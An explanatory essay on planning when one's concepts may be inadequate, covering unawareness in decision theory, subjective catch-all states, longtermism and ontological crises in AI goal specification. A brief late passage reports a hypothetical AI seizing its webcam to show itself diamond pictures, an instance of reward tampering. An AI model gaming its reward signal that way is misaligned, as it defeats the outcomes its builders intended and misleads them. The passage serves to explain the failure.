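# Planning when one's concepts may be inadequate to the world

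## What it means to plan with concepts that may be inadequate

Anyone who makes a plan has to describe the world using a set of concepts, which cover what things exist, what properties they have, and how events might turn out. Philosophers call this set an ontology. Sometimes the ontology is too small or wrong, and the plan's outcome depends on something the planner had no way to describe. How to act well in that position is a problem in decision theory, the study of rational choice. Economists and computer scientists have studied it since the 1980s under the name "unawareness", but few philosophers worked on it until recently.

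*Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), by the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, gives the example of the early industrialists, who weighed many things when they built their factories but not a planet-wide greenhouse effect, because the science of the day gave them no way to think of it. Joseph Fourier suggested in the 1820s that gases in the air might trap heat, and in 1859 John Tyndall showed in the laboratory that carbon dioxide does. Only in the 1890s did the Swedish scientist Arvid Högbom think to calculate how much of the gas factories were emitting, according to the American Institute of Physics history *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026). He was surprised to find that it was roughly as much as natural processes emitted or absorbed.

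The gap can remain even when a planner looks far ahead. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons considered Britain's coal supply over centuries, with graphs that run up to the year 2000, according to The Victorian Web. He worried about scarcity. Britain would never run out of coal entirely, he wrote, but "we may some day have to pay dear for fuel". By 2000, climate scientists had shown that burning coal was heating the Earth, a danger Jevons had not been looking for.

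### The decision table and what it assumes

Decision theorists usually set out a choice as a table. The rows are the acts open to the agent, the columns are states of the world that the agent does not control, and each cell holds the outcome of that act in that state. Here is an invented table for a mill owner of the 1830s who must choose a source of power. The numbers represent how much the owner values each outcome.

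| | Coal stays cheap | Coal becomes dear |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | high output, good profit (100) | engine runs at a loss (−20) |
| Water wheel | modest, steady profit (40) | modest, steady profit (40) |

To choose, the owner needs credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1 and which must add up to 1 across the columns. The expected value of an act is then the sum of the values in its row, each multiplied by the credence in its column:

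EV(act) = Σ P(state) × V(outcome of the act in that state)

If the owner's credence in cheap coal is 0.75, the engine's expected value is 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × (−20) = 70, and the wheel's is 40. The engine has the higher expected value as long as that credence is above one half.

The table works only if its columns are exhaustive, so that one of them is true whatever happens, and each is detailed enough to settle what every act would lead to. If the mill owner cares about people living two centuries later, the table fails, and more care over the price of coal won't fix it.

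Leonard Savage, whose 1954 axioms are among the best-known foundations for this way of choosing, openly acknowledged its limitation. He meant the method for "small worlds", where one can go through the possibilities in advance. He contrasted two principles, looking before you leap and crossing a bridge when you come to it, and wrote that it was "utterly beyond our power to plan a picnic" by the first, a remark his son quotes in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020). Steele and Stefánsson trace the limitation through a short history of the theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took both the outcomes and their probabilities as given, so the agent supplied only desires. Savage let the agent supply the probabilities too, but he still took the states and outcomes as given, in effect assuming that they were correctly specified.

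### Unawareness is not uncertainty

The mill owner is *uncertain* about coal prices and assigns them probabilities, which a merchant's report or a survey of the seams could change. But the owner has no credence about global warming, not even a low one that evidence could raise, because the owner's decision table has no column for that possibility.

For Steele and Stefánsson, someone is aware of a possibility if they could factor it into the decision at the moment of choice, without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. This deliberately broad definition counts as unaware both an industrialist who lacks the science and a job-seeker who knows that work can damage one's health but happens not to think of it. That seems right for a theory of decision, since in both cases the possibility plays no part in the choice, though the job-seeker's unawareness is much easier to cure.

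Awareness of a possibility can also be too vague to help much, and people who have the concept can still misjudge it. In 1896 the chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would raise temperatures by 5 to 6°C. He saw no problem in this. He reckoned that the doubling would take perhaps three thousand years at the rate of burning at the time, and, as AIP notes, a few degrees more hardly sounded bad in chilly Sweden. Another eminent scientist, Walter Nernst, even fantasised about setting fire to useless coal seams to warm the climate. Their mistakes were about how fast warming would happen and whether it would be good.

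Unawareness does not always lead to the wrong act. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, some people saw imported coal as a workable alternative, and the country's effect on the climate played no part in the decision. Steele and Stefánsson think hydropower was arguably still the right choice, even though the people who made it lacked one of the best reasons for it.

### Missing states, missing distinctions and empty concepts

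A tenant who mainly wants to make ends meet is wondering whether to buy a flat. In Steele and Stefánsson's version of this example, the tenant begins with two states: the rent rises, or it stays the same or falls. Two acts and two states make four possibilities. Then the tenant realises that the landlord might sell, leaving no flat to rent at any price. Neither state covers that, so the tenant needs a third, and the four possibilities become six. This is awareness growth by *expansion*.

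Next the tenant hears talk of higher interest rates. A change in rates can occur with any of the states already on the list. If rates matter only to someone with a mortgage, the three possibilities in which the tenant buys each split in two, and the total rises from six to nine. This kind of splitting is called *refinement*. The formal definition treats each possibility as a string of simple facts joined by "and". Pure expansion yields more strings, none of them longer than before, while refinement makes at least some of them longer.

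The two omissions do different harm. A tenant who never thinks of a sale has divided all their credence among possibilities that deserved only part of it. A tenant who never thinks of interest rates may have a complete list of possibilities, but the value in each "buy" cell combines cases the tenant hasn't weighed against each other. In practice the two omissions can be hard to tell apart. A conservationist might release a moth to eat an invasive cactus and overlook the chance that the moth will become a pest itself. Noticing that chance refines her table if the question had never come up, but expands it if she had tacitly assumed the moth was harmless. The mill owner's failure to consider the climate can also be read either way.

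For much of the nineteenth century, most doctors believed that disease came from breathing air fouled by rotting matter. Edwin Chadwick's 1842 sanitary report therefore argued for better house drainage to remove noxious smells, as Halliday (2001) recounts in *Death and miasma in Victorian London*. The reformers built sewers that carried filth from houses into the Thames, which supplied much of London's drinking water. Because cholera travels in water, this measure against miasma helped spread the disease, as *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* points out. Adding a column to the reformers' table would not have been enough, because the miasma that was supposed to cause cholera did not exist. *Ontological revision* means replacing the concepts in which one framed one's beliefs and goals, rather than adding to them.

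A plan based on an empty concept can still succeed. According to the same history, the Romans drained swamps because they blamed the air there for disease. By luck, this reduced malaria, because mosquitoes bred in the swamps.

This kind of failure is hard to notice because the concepts also determine which facts people collect. The physician John Snow argued from 1849 that cholera followed the water supply. But *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* (Greenhalgh, 2021) reports that the official statistics on cholera deaths tracked only what the miasma theory made relevant, such as the height of the ground. In 1853 William Farr, who published the figures, became interested in Snow's idea and added a category for the victims' water source. Even then, when the Board of Health investigated the Soho outbreak of 1854, it looked into ventilation and smells but didn't ask which pump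 the dead had used, and it saw no reason to believe Snow. The theory gave way only after the epidemic of 1866, when 93% of the dead were customers of a single water company.

### Why a failed concept damages goals

Expansion and refinement largely preserve a planner's goals. After an expansion, the old cells keep their values and the planner has a new outcome to judge. After a refinement, the old value still offers some guidance, since it ought to lie somewhere between the values of the parts. A revision may remove even that guidance. Imagine a sanitary board that aimed to leave as little miasma over London as possible. Once the board learns that miasma doesn't exist, either every policy achieves the aim perfectly or none does. The sewers did well on smells and terribly on deaths, but the evidence about cholera doesn't settle which of the two the board should now care about.

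The real reformers wanted less miasma for the sake of health, so they could easily keep that goal when the theory changed. Replanning is much harder when the failed concept defines something the planner wanted for its own sake. The planner can at least test a new belief against evidence, but it is far from clear how to judge a replacement goal.

Much of the formal work does not address this problem. Steele and Stefánsson take the agent's ends as given, and their theory is about planners whose concepts grow. They mention cases in which someone drops a possibility altogether, such as a believer in homeopathy who discovers that it has no physical effect, but leave those for future work.

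### Planning for what one cannot describe

A plan cannot include an instruction about something the planner is unable to represent, but people do learn to tell when their concepts are likely to be inadequate. Someone who has rented the same flat for ten years has little reason to expect a new kind of surprise from it, whereas even advocates of solar geoengineering admit that scientists cannot currently predict its global consequences. The puzzle, as Steele and Stefánsson state it, is how agents can identify the situations in which growth in awareness is more likely, given that any such growth takes them by surprise. They defend a "soft" position, on which a person can expect to discover *something* relevant without being able to say what. On what they call the "hard" position, it makes no sense to say that an agent anticipates growth in awareness at all.

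The most direct way to put that expectation into a table is to add a catch-all column headed "something I have not thought of". This keeps the list formally complete, but the planner then needs a credence for the column and a value for each of its cells, and has very little to base either on. There is also a logical worry that, if the catch-all means every unlisted possibility, the planner seems to need a grasp of the full range of possibilities to know what is left over. Steele and Stefánsson therefore prefer a more modest placeholder for whatever the agent suspects is missing from the list.

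Another device is to give the agent imprecise credences, meaning a set of probability distributions, when the evidence does not single one out. Suppose the mill owner can say only that the probability of cheap coal lies between 0.4 and 0.7. The engine's expected value then runs from 28 to 64, while the wheel's is still 40, so some of the distributions favour the engine and others the wheel. On one common reading, the two acts are then incomparable. Neither is better, and they are not equally good, because a small improvement to one would not make it better than the other.

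Planning with inadequate concepts is harder over long periods. On AIP's figures, the coal the world burned in 1896 raised the level of carbon dioxide by scarcely a thousandth, so a mill owner could safely ignore the climate in a ten-year plan, though leaving it out of a two-hundred-year plan was a serious omission. Mistakes in long plans are also harder to correct. A planner who misjudges the price of coal will see the mistake in the accounts within a few seasons, but effects on the climate arrive long after the people who could have changed course are dead. The longer a plan runs, the more likely it is that the people living with its results will describe them in terms the planner didn't have. These problems are most serious for longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are of particular moral importance in many present decisions, because someone who cares about everyone who will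 ever live can safely ignore very few considerations.

There are six main views about what to do. The first is to assign a probability and a value to possibilities no one has imagined, and the second is to state goals so that they still apply after one's concepts change. The third is to make plans that people can correct along the way, and the fourth is to keep options open for successors who know more. The last two are more sceptical, and hold that one should suspend judgement about what is best in the long run, or act only on the consequences one can assess. Proponents of these views disagree about three questions: whether a person's present beliefs have any connection to the beliefs they will hold once their concepts have changed, whether past surprises are evidence about future ones, and whether an agent can find out what it is missing.

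## Giving unimagined possibilities a probability and a value

Leaving unimagined possibilities out of a decision table has the same effect on the choice as giving them a credence of zero, or as assuming that they would affect every act equally. Sometimes this is harmless. As Steele and Stefánsson note, someone choosing a pension can ignore a meteorite that would wipe out every fund alike. But a planner who expects surprises, and expects them to matter more for one act than for another, can't defend either assumption. She would do better to state her view openly, by assigning a probability to a surprise and a value to each act if one occurs. She can then keep the decision table and the rule of maximising expected value, and treat unawareness as one more kind of uncertainty.

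The best argument for giving unimagined possibilities a probability and a value is that the columns of ordinary decision tables are already vague. The mill owner's column "coal becomes dear" covers strikes, flooded pits and new taxes, and the owner can put a value on it without listing them. Steele and Stefánsson describe a commuter who is choosing between a bicycle and a car and allows for "some unusual road incident", which might be a collision between cars or a flock of magpies swooping at cyclists. The commuter can judge how likely such an incident is, and prefer the car if one happens, without thinking of either example. "Something I have not thought of" is vaguer, but on this view the difference is one of degree.

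### The subjective catch-all

Steele and Stefánsson call their modest placeholder a *subjective* catch-all. It stands for what the agent suspects she is missing, not everything she is missing, so an agent who suspects nothing has no catch-all. Steele and Stefánsson mention the philosopher Chloé de Canson's view that a rational agent would always give some probability to having missed something, but their general theory doesn't depend on it, because they also want to describe people who don't suspect that their list of possibilities is incomplete.

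Their table for an agent who does expect surprises, with two acts *f* and *g*, looks like this:

| | E1 | … | En | ?? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f* | *f*(E1) | … | *f*(En) | *f*(??) |
| *g* | *g*(E1) | … | *g*(En) | *g*(??) |

The events E1 to En are the most detailed list the agent can make. She doesn't assume that they settle every detail, so *f*(E1) may cover several outcomes that she can't yet tell apart. The column "??" is the subjective catch-all, for possibilities that fit none of the listed events. The agent therefore allows for both refinement within the listed events and expansion beyond them.

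Once the "??" column is in place, expansion becomes a kind of refinement. If the tenant in the earlier example had included this column, they would have split it into "flat sold" and a smaller "??" when it occurred to them that the landlord might sell. The approach needs little new theory because the agent already knows how to handle a column that later divides.

### Caution without a special rule

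Steele and Stefánsson apply the table to solar geoengineering. One proposed method is to inject reflective particles into the stratosphere, much as large volcanic eruptions do, so that a little more sunlight bounces back into space and the planet cools. Nobody has tried this at close to the scale needed. A policymaker may expect side effects that she can't yet describe, and suspect that some contingency outside her list would make deployment much better or much worse than she thinks.

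They give no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the policymaker has a credence of 0.9 that one of the known events will occur, and that in each of them deploying is better than refraining by 10 units. The other 0.1 goes to the catch-all. Let *d* be the value of deploying minus the value of refraining in that column. Then:

EV(deploy) − EV(refrain) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × *d* = 9 + 0.1*d*

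Deployment has the lower expected value when *d* is below −90. If her credence in the known events is 0.8, the difference is 8 + 0.2*d*, and the threshold rises to −40. For a credence *p* in the known events, the threshold is −10 × *p*/(1 − *p*).

| Credence in the known events | Credence in the catch-all | Deployment loses if *d* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −990 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −90 |
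| 0.8 | 0.2 | −40 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −10 |

A policymaker with a credence of 0.8 in the known events who puts *d* at −60 will not deploy, even though she thinks deployment better in every event she can describe. Steele and Stefánsson consider the objection that going by expected value is reckless when one anticipates nasty surprises. They reply that the model allows for this kind of caution, and that the reckless policymaker is the one who calculates over the known events alone.

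It matters that *d* is a difference, because refraining has its own cell in the "??" column, where continued warming may also have unforeseen effects. Suppose the unforeseen effects are worth −100 if the policymaker deploys and −50 if she refrains, so that *d* is −50. Deployment then comes out ahead by 4 units with a credence of 0.9 in the known events, but falls behind by 2 with a credence of 0.8.

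Adding the column does not always favour caution either. If deployment were worse than refraining by 10 units in every known event, a policymaker who gave the catch-all a credence of 0.1 and valued *d* at more than +90 would still choose deployment. The column favours caution only when she expects the surprises to be bad, and worse for deployment than for refraining.

### Reading the numbers off a person's choices

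Few people could say straight away what value they give to "??". Decision theorists usually handle such difficulties by inferring the numbers from what a person prefers.

The policymaker can ask herself whether she would deploy supposing that one of the known events will occur, and whether she would deploy all things considered. If she answers yes to the first question and no to the second, and her preferences are otherwise coherent, the catch-all must explain the difference. On the invented figures, with a credence of 0.9 in the known events, these answers imply that *d* is below −90. If she answers yes to both, *d* is not below −90.

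However, one reversal is not enough to determine her credence and her value separately, because she could make the same choice whether she thought a surprise unlikely but terrible or likelier but milder. For example, a catch-all with a credence of 0.1 and a *d* of −100 makes deployment worse by 1 unit overall, and so does one with a credence of 0.2 and a *d* of −45.

The method can also work inside a single column. Steele and Stefánsson take the event "geoengineering causes severe smog". The policymaker can fully picture one version of it, in which there is smog but natural systems otherwise carry on as before. She suspects there are other versions, which she can describe only with a local catch-all, "severe smog, and otherwise not as before". If she would deploy geoengineering given the version she can picture, but not given smog in general, her answers show that she is pessimistic about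 the other versions.

The comparison requires a fully specified case to set against the vague one. But the agent may suspect that every event on her list lacks the same distinction, as every "buy" cell in the tenant's table lacked the distinction between high and low interest rates. The tenant's preference between renting and buying already includes whatever they vaguely feel about the missing factor, both given that the rent rises and given that it stays the same, so neither case can serve as a baseline. Steele and Stefánsson accept that no set of conditional preferences can then isolate the agent's attitude to what she is missing. This is a serious gap, since a missing concept may well affect everything in the table.

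### Karni and Vierø's theorem

The economists Karni and Vierø (2014) went further in *Awareness of Unawareness*, asking what a person's choices must be like for an observer to infer the probability and value that the person assigns to a surprise. They start from a patient who must choose between two drugs for the same condition. The *Journal of Economic Theory* published the article in 2017.

Each drug can succeed or fail, but it might also have some long-term effect that nobody has foreseen. This third result, *x*, means "none of the above". A state of the world specifies what each drug would do, so two drugs with three possible results each give nine states. The patient can fully describe the four states in which each drug either succeeds or fails. In the other five, at least one drug has result *x*. Building the states this way allows a surprise to be more likely with one act than with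 another. For example, a patient may be confident that a long-established drug has no unforeseen effects but think that a new one might.

They insist that the person can have preferences only over offers that someone could honour. An offer to deliver "whatever unknown consequence turns up" can be honoured if one turns up, but if both drugs succeed, there is nothing to deliver. So they allow offers to deliver *x* only in the five states that contain an *x*. The person then ranks these offers, and lotteries over them, in line with seven axioms.

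| Axiom | What it means for the person's preferences |
|---|---|
| Preorder | If A is not better than B, and B is not better than C, then A is not better than C. Nor are two options ever each better than the other. |
| Archimedean | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is better than B and another is worse. Nothing is infinitely good or bad. |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, leaves their order unchanged. |
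| Extended indifference | Two lotteries are equally good if they give the same chances of each consequence in every state. |
| Monotonicity | If two options differ in only one state that the person thinks possible, she ranks them by what they give her there. |
| Nontriviality | She prefers at least one option to another. |
| Separability | How she ranks prizes paid in the states with an *x* does not depend on what she would get in the other states. |

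Karni and Vierø prove that a person satisfies all seven axioms exactly when her choices maximise expected value, with a single set of probabilities over all nine states and a single utility (the economists' term for value) for each known consequence and for *x*. The probabilities are unique, and so are the utilities once one has chosen a zero and a unit, as with temperature. The first six axioms are enough to derive the probabilities, including the probability of discovering something unknown. Without separability, the utility of *x* could change with the rest of the offer, so the unknown would have no single value.

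One might measure the probability by offering the patient a bet that gives her the best known consequence if nothing new turns up and the worst if something does. If she finds this exactly as good as a lottery with a 90% chance of the best consequence and a 10% chance of the worst, her credence in a surprise is 0.1. One can then find the utility of *x* by having her compare it with lotteries over known consequences that take effect only if something new turns up. These bets separate the credence from the value, which a single reversal of preference could not do.

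Here is their drug example with invented numbers. The old drug succeeds with probability 0.6 and fails with probability 0.4. The new one succeeds with probability 0.7, fails with probability 0.2 and does something unforeseen with probability 0.1. Let success be worth 1, failure 0 and the unforeseen result *u*. The old drug is then worth 0.6 and the new one 0.7 + 0.1*u*, so the patient should take the old one if *u* is below −1, that is, if she considers an unforeseen effect further below failure than success is above it. Such a patient would take the old drug but would rather bet on the new one succeeding. Karni and Vierø point out that this pair of choices is a sign that she is aware of her unawareness. A patient who had thought only of success and failure would have no reason to bet on one drug and take the other.

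### An estimate or a feeling?

Karni and Vierø interpret the utility of *x* as the person's attitude to the unknown, where a higher number means excitement and a lower one means fear. They can hardly interpret it as the value of a particular outcome, because *x* might stand for one consequence, infinitely many, or none.

Steele and Stefánsson disagree. They accept that a taste for surprise can matter, as when part of a film festival's appeal is the chance of discovering a genre one has never heard of. But they think a policymaker can also use evidence to judge the catch-all. She might give it a negative value because the unforeseen results of major new technologies have tended to disrupt natural and social systems.

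If the number given to unimagined possibilities expresses a feeling, then a nervous policymaker and an adventurous one could face the same evidence and reach opposite decisions about the world's climate, and no one could fault either of them. That may be acceptable when someone is choosing a holiday, but it is a poor basis for a decision that mainly affects other people, who may not share the policymaker's temperament. If the number is an estimate, people can judge it by how well it is supported, as a public decision requires, but then there has to be something to support it.

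The theorem lets an observer work out which numbers a coherent person acts on, but not whether she has good reason to act on them.

### The argument applied to the far future

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) rely on this approach to argue that people facing today's most important decisions ought to choose an option that is close to the best for the far future. A later version of the paper appears in the collection *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025).

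Greaves and MacAskill raise the problem of unawareness themselves. They imagine someone in the Middle Ages who wants to benefit the far future. This person would probably not have thought of the benefits of science, and so would not have seen the value of making the scientific revolution happen sooner. They might instead have supported spreading Christianity, perhaps by violence. People today have some reason to think that they are in the same position. This raises the question of whether they should give up on expected value when thinking about the far future.

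Greaves and MacAskill think not. One of their arguments is that everybody works with coarse models that leave out distinctions, some of them because nobody has thought of them. Noticing such a distinction might change the expected values and so the decision. But learning a new fact about which state is actual might do that too, and nobody thinks a decision was irrational merely because the agent lacked a fact. An act should be judged by whether it is rational *ex ante*, that is, given what the agent has to go on when choosing.

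Their other argument concerns possibilities missing from the model altogether. The agent can add a catch-all state, "all the other possibilities I haven't thought of". Spelling out part of it later might again change the expected values, but that would not make it irrational to have acted on the earlier ones. (They also consider options that nobody has thought of, which trouble them less. An undiscovered option might be the best of all, but an agent can still assess the options she has.)

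The comparison with missing facts is only partly convincing. Someone who doesn't know whether interest rates will rise can still imagine both cases, value each and take an average. If they have never thought of interest rates, they can't work out that average and have to value the undivided cell directly. The commuter's "unusual road incident" shows that this need not be irrational, but not that the value is any good. The argument is also rather too lenient on the medieval benefactor. If he adds a catch-all column and gives it much the same value whatever he does, paying for a crusade may be perfectly rational by his own standards. Most people who worry about unawareness want to know whether their estimates of long-run value are worth acting on, not whether they could be blamed.

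Greaves and MacAskill accept that unawareness can affect which credences and values are reasonable, and they consider their own figures reasonable after allowing for it. For example, they estimate that a billion dollars of carefully targeted spending on research and policy work on the safety of advanced AI would cut the risk of a catastrophe at least as bad as human extinction by at least 1 in 100,000.

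The arithmetic of the geoengineering case shows how much they require of that judgement. Suppose a donor gives a credence of 0.9 (again an invented figure) to the events she can describe and 0.1 to the catch-all. In the events she can describe, the spending cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000. It then does more harm than good overall if it raises the risk in the catch-all by more than 9 in 100,000 on average. Greaves and MacAskill think it would be too pessimistic to suppose that such work is no likelier to succeed than to backfire, and that seems right about its foreseeable effects. But to rely on the sign of the total, the donor must also believe, with no obvious basis, that the unforeseen effects of a billion dollars don't raise the risk by that much.

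### What fixes the value of the catch-all?

The main objection to this approach is that people who agree about everything they can describe can still reach opposite conclusions. Suppose two policymakers both have a credence of 0.9 in the known events, and both think that deploying solar geoengineering is better by 10 units in each. One sets *d*, the advantage of deployment in the unimagined possibilities, at −60 and the other sets it at −120. Deployment is then better by 3 units overall for the first and worse by 3 for the second. Neither is inconsistent, and neither can point to a fact that the other has overlooked.

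Setting *d* at zero wouldn't be neutral either. If the unforeseen harms of past technologies usually outweighed the unforeseen benefits, *d* should be negative. But people may notice the dangers of acting more readily than the dangers of doing nothing, in which case the considerations they have missed would tend to favour action. There is no obvious way to weigh these two arguments against each other, and no reason to expect them to cancel exactly.

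The credence in surprises is no easier to determine. When explorers mapped new regions of the Earth, each discovery left less to discover. But Karni and Vierø observe that the discovery of atoms and of the structure of DNA raised new questions and left people with a sense that they were more ignorant than they had thought. Their framework allows the credence in surprises to rise, fall or stay the same after a discovery.

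A policymaker might refuse to name a single value because the most she can say is that *d* lies between −200 and +50. With a credence of 0.9 in the known events, the advantage of deploying then lies between −11 and +14, and she may conclude that the two acts are incomparable. Karni and Vierø's theorem doesn't refute her, because it assumes the preorder axiom, which her preferences violate. She holds that deployment with some small extra benefit is better than plain deployment, yet that neither is better or worse than refraining, and the axiom rules out this pattern. Using the theorem to show that the catch-all must have a definite value therefore assumes the point in dispute. Whether she should also suspend judgement about the long run is a separate question, on which sceptics have their own arguments.

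Steele and Stefánsson reply to such doubts that people already make choices of this kind. Film-lovers, for example, decide whether to go to a festival even though they can't yet describe what they may like best about it. The philosopher Laurie Paul doubts that people can evaluate kinds of experience they haven't had, and thinks they can rely only on the value of discovery itself. Steele and Stefánsson answer that someone can judge whether an experience is worth choosing without knowing what it will be like. They admit that the commuter leaves out details because they don't matter to the decision, whereas someone who expects to become more aware suspects, with regret, that the missing details do matter. But they don't think this difference matters much, since the same table can represent either person.

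The reply shows that vagueness alone doesn't prevent someone from assigning a credence and a value to a possibility. But the festival-goer has been to festivals, or knows people who have, and the commuter has been making the trip for years. Their vague categories summarize cases they know something about, and they will soon find out if they are badly wrong. The policymaker has no past cases of planetary geoengineering to learn from. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that she can draw on how other new technologies turned out, and that her present credences should match those she expects to have once she is more aware. Both suggestions may help, though each depends on a claim that other philosophers dispute.

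For short-run plans in familiar territory, giving unimagined possibilities a probability and a value is reasonable and often makes little difference. In less familiar cases, one can still use the calculation to find what value would change the decision. A policymaker who has no idea what *d* is can learn that it would have to be below −90 to change her mind, and ask whether that is credible. If the threshold is very far from any plausible value, she can act without settling on a value for *d*. With the AI safety estimate, the threshold is close enough to zero that the decision depends on the unsupported part of the judgement.

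All of these calculations also use the planner's present scale of value. A sanitary board in the 1840s could have kept a column for causes of disease that nobody had thought of and given it a generous probability. But if the board aimed to minimize miasma, it would still have valued the outcomes in that column by how much miasma they involved.

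## Stating goals so that they survive a change of concepts

A catch-all column doesn't help a sanitary board that aims to minimize miasma and then learns that miasma doesn't exist. Some researchers conclude that a planner's first task, before estimating probabilities, is to keep the goal meaningful when its terms change. Most of them study artificial agents, because a programmer has to specify a machine's goal exactly and can't count on the machine to infer what she meant.

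The board's predicament is an *ontological crisis*, a term from de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmer can state this goal in terms of the movement of atoms. The agent then replaces its model with a quantum one, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. A goal defined by the movement of atoms can't give a value to any state in the new model, so the agent has no basis for preferring one act to another.

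A human physicist in the same position would go on adjusting the thermostat. The difficulty is to write down the rule she follows.

### De Blanc's method

De Blanc leaves the old goal unchanged and builds a map from the new ontology to it. He works with *finite-state models*, which have a finite number of hidden states that the agent never observes directly. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to its next state, and that state produces an observation. For each action *x*, a table T^x gives the probability of each possible next state from each current state. A single table A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The agent's possible actions and observations stay the same when it switches models.

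Call the old ontology O₀ and the new one O₁. The agent's utility function U gives a number to every state in O₀. The map φ (phi) runs from O₁ to O₀, so the agent can take a state it now believes in, find what it corresponds to in the old model, and look up the value there. A new state may not correspond to exactly one old state, so φ is stochastic, which means that it gives each new state *s* a probability distribution over the old states *r*. The translated goal is the average:

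U′(s) = (U ∘ φ)(s) = Σ φ(r | s) × U(r), summed over the old states r

The hard part is choosing φ. De Blanc wants it to depend only on the structure of the models. The names of the states are no guide, since states called "hot" in two models might behave quite differently. If the models have the same structure, φ should match their states one to one, and if they have nearly the same structure, it should come close to a one-to-one match. He expects a reasonable match because both are models of the same reality.

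He judges a candidate map by checking whether each model can stand in for the other, which computer scientists call *bisimulation*. This requires a second map, from the old ontology to the new, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not exactly undo φ. If we translate a state from the new model into the old one, use the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translate the prediction back, the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the models should also agree as nearly as possible about what the agent will observe.

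His measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which shows how badly a distribution Q approximates a distribution P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) × log [P(i) / Q(i)]

It is zero when the two are identical, and it grows as Q gives less probability to outcomes that are likely under P. For a whole table, one adds up the divergences of its columns. The best pair of maps is the one that makes this total smallest:

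Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

### A corridor with five places

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and if it tries to go past an end it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five places.

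His program started from random maps and kept making small changes that reduced the total. It got stuck at several different answers, and the best of ten runs gave this φ:

| | New place 1 | New place 2 | New place 3 | New place 4 | New place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old place 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
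| Old place 4 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Translated utility** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column shows which old places a new place corresponds to. The new ends match the old ends, and the new middle place is about half old place 2 and half old place 3. Since only old place 4 had any value, the utility of each new place is its entry in the row for old place 4. The right end keeps a utility of 1, and the agent goes and stands there, as most people would want it to.

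The fit is not perfect. Suppose the agent is at new place 2 and moves right, which takes it to place 3. In the old model, the corresponding move goes from old place 2 to old place 3. The map back turns old place 3 into new place 4 with probability 0.715 and into new place 3 with probability only 0.283. The prediction is therefore poor, with a divergence of about 1.8 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. But the old model is exactly right at new place 4, where it predicts that a step to the right brings the agent to the end.

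The example is a fairly easy case for the method, because the agent could always see whether it was at the right end. "At the right end" and "three steps from the left end" described the same place in the old corridor, but they describe different places in the new one, and the programmer might have meant either. De Blanc concedes that someone might conceivably want the agent to stop one step short of the right end because the corridor is longer than expected. The numbers in U are the same under either description, so no map between the models can recover which one the programmer had in mind.

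Translation might also turn a smooth goal into a step function. For example, an old model might have ten positions along a line, numbered 0 to 9, and an agent that wants to get as far along as possible, so U(x) = x. The new model has a hundred positions, numbered 0 to 99. If φ maps each block of ten to one old position, the agent is indifferent between positions 90 and 99, though anyone who wanted to reach the end of the line would prefer 99.

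The reply is that φ is stochastic and can blend one step into the next. If the four old places in the corridor had been worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, the five new ones would be worth 1, 2, about 2.5, 3 and 4, with no flat step. The method doesn't require a smooth result, though, because it selects maps for accurate prediction. A programmer could add a rule that the new utility should be as smooth or simple as possible while its average over each block matches the old value. But she would then need preferences about how her preferences should extend, and the original goal doesn't contain those.

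De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, defines it only for finite-state models, and says that it isn't computationally tractable for large ones. It also doesn't cover an agent whose sensors change. In a 2011 discussion on the online forum LessWrong, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter thought it premature to look for algorithms when so many philosophical questions were open. Another asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback-Leibler divergence, whose value depends on which distribution comes first.

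The method's most serious limit for a planner is that it needs both ontologies, so it can repair a plan only after a revision. The Victorian reformers couldn't have built a map from bacteria to miasma, because they had no model with bacteria in it. De Blanc suggests that a programmer could specify a family of ontologies and translate the goal into all of them before switching the agent on. That would help only in the easier cases, where the programmer can foresee the revision.

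### Goals about perceptions

An agent can avoid the crisis if its goal refers only to its perceptions, because what it sees and hears doesn't depend on its theory of the world. AIXI, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter for an agent with unlimited computing power, works this way. It tries to maximize the numbers that arrive through a reward channel, whatever it comes to believe about their source.

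De Blanc rejects this solution because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those effects. The agent may find it easier to interfere with the signal than to produce the effects. In *Ontology identification*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a machine meant to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. If its goal is to see diamonds through a webcam, it can take control of the webcam and show itself pictures of diamonds.

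Such a goal can go wrong even when no one cheats, as the London sewers show. "Less stench in the streets" meant the same thing after the miasma theory was abandoned, but it had never been a good guide to health.

### Goals that name a role

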